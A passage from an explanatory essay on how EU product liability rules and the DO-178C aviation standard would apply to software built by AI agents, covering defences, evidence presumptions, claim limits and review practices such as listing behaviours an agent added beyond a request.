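Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including how people could foreseeably use the product. A winter holiday is foreseeable, and most people would expect a heating app not to let their pipes freeze. A court could therefore find the app defective even though it met its specification. In the terms used earlier, the company verified the software but failed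 to validate it.

The company could try several defences, but none of them mentions its own specification:

- It could prove that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. A company's internal document isn't a legal requirement. Following a voluntary standard probably wouldn't be enough either, and the FAA says that even its circular on DO-178C isn't mandatory.
- It could prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This test is objective, so it doesn't matter that the agent's tests missed the problem. Everyone knows that pipes freeze. Member states may also remove this defence in some cases.
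- It could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. But this doesn't work if the cause was software within its control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety.

The company can't exclude liability to the family in its terms of use. If a third party, such as the agent's supplier, also contributed to the damage, the family's compensation stays the same, though the company may try to recover some of the money.

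The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in complex cases. Once the family has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

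Relevant evidence could include the requirements, the tests and the agent's session records. People can bring claims up to ten years after a product goes on sale, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A company that can't say who approved a rule, because an agent wrote it and nobody kept the session records, will find it harder to defend itself.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It mostly excludes property and data used for work. If a shop loses $120 because an agent misread its refund rule, it has no claim under the directive, though it may have one under its contract with the developer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

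### What such rules would cost ordinary software

DO-178C would be a poor fit for most software. A team has to maintain links between thousands of requirements, tests and pieces of code, and update them after every change. When a team changes approved software, the FAA circular calls for an analysis of what the change affects and how much the team must verify again. *ESBMC* notes that turning even a finished formal proof into certification evidence takes significant expert effort.

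Agents might reduce that work. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) proposes using language models to draft both high-level and low-level requirements for airborne software, and agents could also maintain the links. But this mainly saves writing, and the standard's strictest duties concern checking. If people can't trust an agent to check its own work, they still have to review it, and they may have more to review as agents produce more.

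A shop's software doesn't need to meet all 71 objectives, even under DO-178C, which sets none for software with no effect on safety (level E). A more useful idea to borrow is matching the checking to the harm a mistake could do. A change to the colour of a button then goes live immediately, while a change to who can open the payroll database waits for a second person to check it.

The rule on derived requirements would also be easy to copy. At the end of each task, an agent could send the requester a list of every behaviour it added that the request didn't cover. If a feature involved 20 such decisions and each took the requester 30 seconds to judge, the review would take ten minutes. The list would still miss some decisions. An agent that read "refunds over $100" as applying to each refund separately would classify that behaviour as part of the request and wouldn't list it. The altitude-hold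 gap is easier to report because no requirement mentions a failed sensor.

Under product liability, a company pays for insurance, records and claims instead of prescribed checks. To ease the burden on small software firms, the directive lets a larger manufacturer agree by contract not to recover compensation from them. The European Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits by December 2030, including whether companies can still get product liability insurance.
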